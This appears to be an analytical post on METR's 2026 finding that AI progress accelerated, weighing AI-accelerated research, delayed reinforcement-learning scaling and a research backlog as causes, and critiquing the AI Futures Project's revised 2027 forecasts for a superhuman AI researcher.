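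In 2024 the ECI began rising faster while OpenAI's loss hardly changed, but in 2026 the loss began falling faster while the overall ECI stayed on its existing trend. The earlier comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 implied a gain of about 10 ECI points for each 0.028 drop in loss. At that rate, the fall in loss between February and September 2026 would have added roughly 33 points to OpenAI's best score, but the score rose by only about 10.

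According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they benefit from generating many tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a reasoning model can write thousands before it answers. This is only a hypothesis, from a note that had less review than METR's usual reports.

### Three explanations

The most consequential explanation is that AI is speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If AI is the main cause, better models will lead to faster research and still better models, so the new slope should keep getting steeper.

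This explanation requires a very large effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. In METR's eight-parameter model, for example, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold. Algorithms would then have to improve 2.6 times as fast, because on a logarithmic scale

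(2 × (ln 2.6 + ln 5) − ln 2.6)/ln 5 = 2.6

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labor, so researchers have to work about 2.6² ≈ 7 times as fast for algorithms to improve 2.6 times as fast. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of around 12.

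The agreement between 10 and 12 is encouraging, but self-reports may be badly inflated. In August, Kokotajlo put the speed-up for programmers at a factor of 2. If researchers as a whole were only twice as fast, the same formula implies that overall progress would increase by 26%, far too little to account for most of a doubling. A reliable measurement of how much AI helps researchers would therefore be one of the best tests of this explanation.

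A second possibility is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the writer nostalgebraist points out that the rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025, but that the overall frontier did not speed up twice. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the first speedup, because agents were not yet good enough.

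The scores from Epoch AI partly support this. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points between March 2023 and August 2024, jumped by more than 7 with o1-mini, and then rose by about 16 points a year until April 2026. Anthropic's scores show no similar break in 2024. But in February 2025, its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 7.5 points higher than Anthropic's best model four months earlier. This jump came well before Anthropic's slope changed, so the argument works only if Anthropic scaled up the new training much later than it introduced it.

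Reinforcement learning can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss record because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had. The timing closely matches the break, and gw argues that METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

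These causes can overlap. AI may have helped OpenAI clear its backlog, and METR itself thinks other factors contributed to Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. But they lead to very different forecasts. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, AECI is now rising by 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before:

| Main cause of the acceleration | What happens to the slope | Gain over the next year |
|---|---|---|
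| A one-time catch-up | Returns to 15 points a year | 15 points |
| A lasting change in training | Stays at 29 points a year | 29 points |
| AI speeding up research | Rises steadily from 29 to 58 points a year | 42 points |

*The last row assumes that the slope doubles every year. It is an illustration, not an estimate.*

An equal-weight average gives 29 points, the same as extending the new line, but it hides the 27-point range across the three outcomes. A linear pool keeps all three outcomes, but the forecaster still has to choose the weights, and the benchmark scores that revealed the break are little help in choosing them.

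### Data that could separate them

Waiting a year would help, because the forecasts in the table differ by much more than the noise in the scores. Several kinds of data could give an answer sooner.

OpenAI could test for a backlog by training small models of the same size, on the same data, with its methods from 2024, 2025 and 2026. It could then list when researchers first had each idea that lowered the loss. If most of the gain came from ideas that were at least a year old when OpenAI adopted them, the fast rate should not last.

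For reinforcement learning, the most useful record would show how much compute Anthropic used for it each month, alongside the gains from the same base model. If a speed-up tracks the growth in this compute, it should fade once reinforcement learning compute can no longer grow faster than the company's total compute.

A direct test of AI's contribution would randomly assign research projects to teams with and without the newest internal models. Companies may be unwilling to slow down large projects for this, but they could run the test on smaller ones. Comparable data from other developers would also help, because if AI is the main cause of the speedup, companies with similarly strong internal models should speed up at about the same time, even if they adopted reinforcement learning in different years.

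METR apparently saw some of this data at Anthropic, including compute figures for each stage of training. That is a good reason to give its judgment more weight than an outsider's reading of the public chart.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecasts on November 10, five days after METR's report. They first converted METR's findings into a quantity their model produces, the speed-up in overall progress due to AI, and got 1.7. METR's numbers give almost the same result, 1.72, because 80% of the extra 0.9 in AECI growth is 0.72.

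They then compared this with their August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Others had also expected less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The forecasters tried several simpler methods because their model had failed to predict the speed-up. Each estimates when a company will have a *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR), that is, when it would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI.

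| Method | What it extends | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff reports of how much AI helps them, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra point on research | July or December 2027 |
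| Tom Davidson's toy model | Faster progress from software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

For uplift per ECI point, the December date assumes that the staff reports are accurate, and the July date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. Most of the simple methods leave out further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. The staff reports may be too optimistic, which would make the mid-2028 date too early.

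For the last row of the table, the forecasters kept the AI Futures Model and its August inputs but discarded every run that didn't match the new estimate. The remaining runs give an earlier date than the straight line partly because their AI is already better at research. In the median run, the AI matches a typical human researcher's judgment about experiments by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this excluded many of the runs that had accelerated more steeply to reach 1.7.

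The final forecasts are judgments based on all of this. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change, and warned that they had worked quickly and might have made modeling errors.

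### Filtering on an uncertain number

Filtering is a reasonable way to update a simulation, but it can make a forecast overconfident if it ignores the error in an estimate. Suppose the August model gave a 70% chance to a November speed-up of 1.2, 26% to 1.4 and 4% to 1.7. Keeping only the runs at 1.7 raises their share to 100%. But if the estimate of 1.7 has a standard error of 0.3, the true speed-up could easily be lower. Weighting each group of runs by how likely it was to produce that estimate gives 47%, 42% and 11%, so the fastest runs become almost three times as likely but remain a small minority.

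That calculation may be too cautious, because it assumes the August probabilities are right. A forecaster who gave the model a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and gave 1.7 a 50% chance in that case, would end up at 30% instead of 11%. The answer depends on how much to trust a model that has just made a large error, which can't be determined from the model itself.

METR's wide range also makes the speed of any feedback loop uncertain. If AI's extra contribution grew from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled every 3.3 months. With AI's share kept at 80%, METR's lower figure of 1.3 gives a November contribution of 0.24 and a doubling time of almost two years, while its upper figure of 3 gives a contribution of 1.6 and a doubling time of two months. Extrapolating to 2027 from any one of these numbers hides most of the uncertainty.

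### How much the agreement is worth

Five of the six methods give dates in 2027, but they are far from independent. The research-taste line and the filtered model both depend on METR's estimate of the acceleration. The labor uplift and automation-level methods use other data, but both sets come from Anthropic. Mowshowitz also cites Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. It also uses Anthropic's automation data, so it adds little to the AI Futures Project's forecast from automation levels.

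One wrong number from Anthropic could shift several of these dates together, so averaging them would help little. OpenAI's loss record is more independent because it came from another company and after the revision. But a backlog of human research could explain it, which weakens the support it adds.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepted the same evidence but reached a more moderate conclusion. He updated strongly toward AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately toward an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He updated less toward the explosion because compute could still become a bottleneck later. A doubling of progress without faster growth in compute is evidence against the strongest version of the view that compute limits progress, but not against a bottleneck that appears at a higher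 level of automation.

He also points out that people who doubt AI's role should still move their forecasts earlier, because if AI contributed little, some other part of research became more productive than expected. This is a strong argument about the present pace, but it wouldn't hold if the progress came from a backlog that is now used up.

Trend lines did the most to reveal the changes of 2026, since both AECI and the loss record departed from their past trends. The scaling law showed that the slow years were unusual too, which OpenAI's trend line could not show. A forecaster using only the time trend would have treated 0.022 a year as normal and the new rate as a sevenfold acceleration. Judgment then influenced the forecasts most, through METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80%.

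The August error was easy to see because all these inputs were in one model. A pool of forecasters' dates has no variable for AI's effect on research, so its organizer would have had to wait for each forecaster to revise. The AI Futures Project could compare its old distribution with the new estimate within days. But using a single model also let one uncertain number shift the whole forecast, whereas a pool would have changed less if some of its members had doubted METR's estimate. Half of the filtered model's runs reach SAR by February 2027, so at least that forecast can be tested soon.
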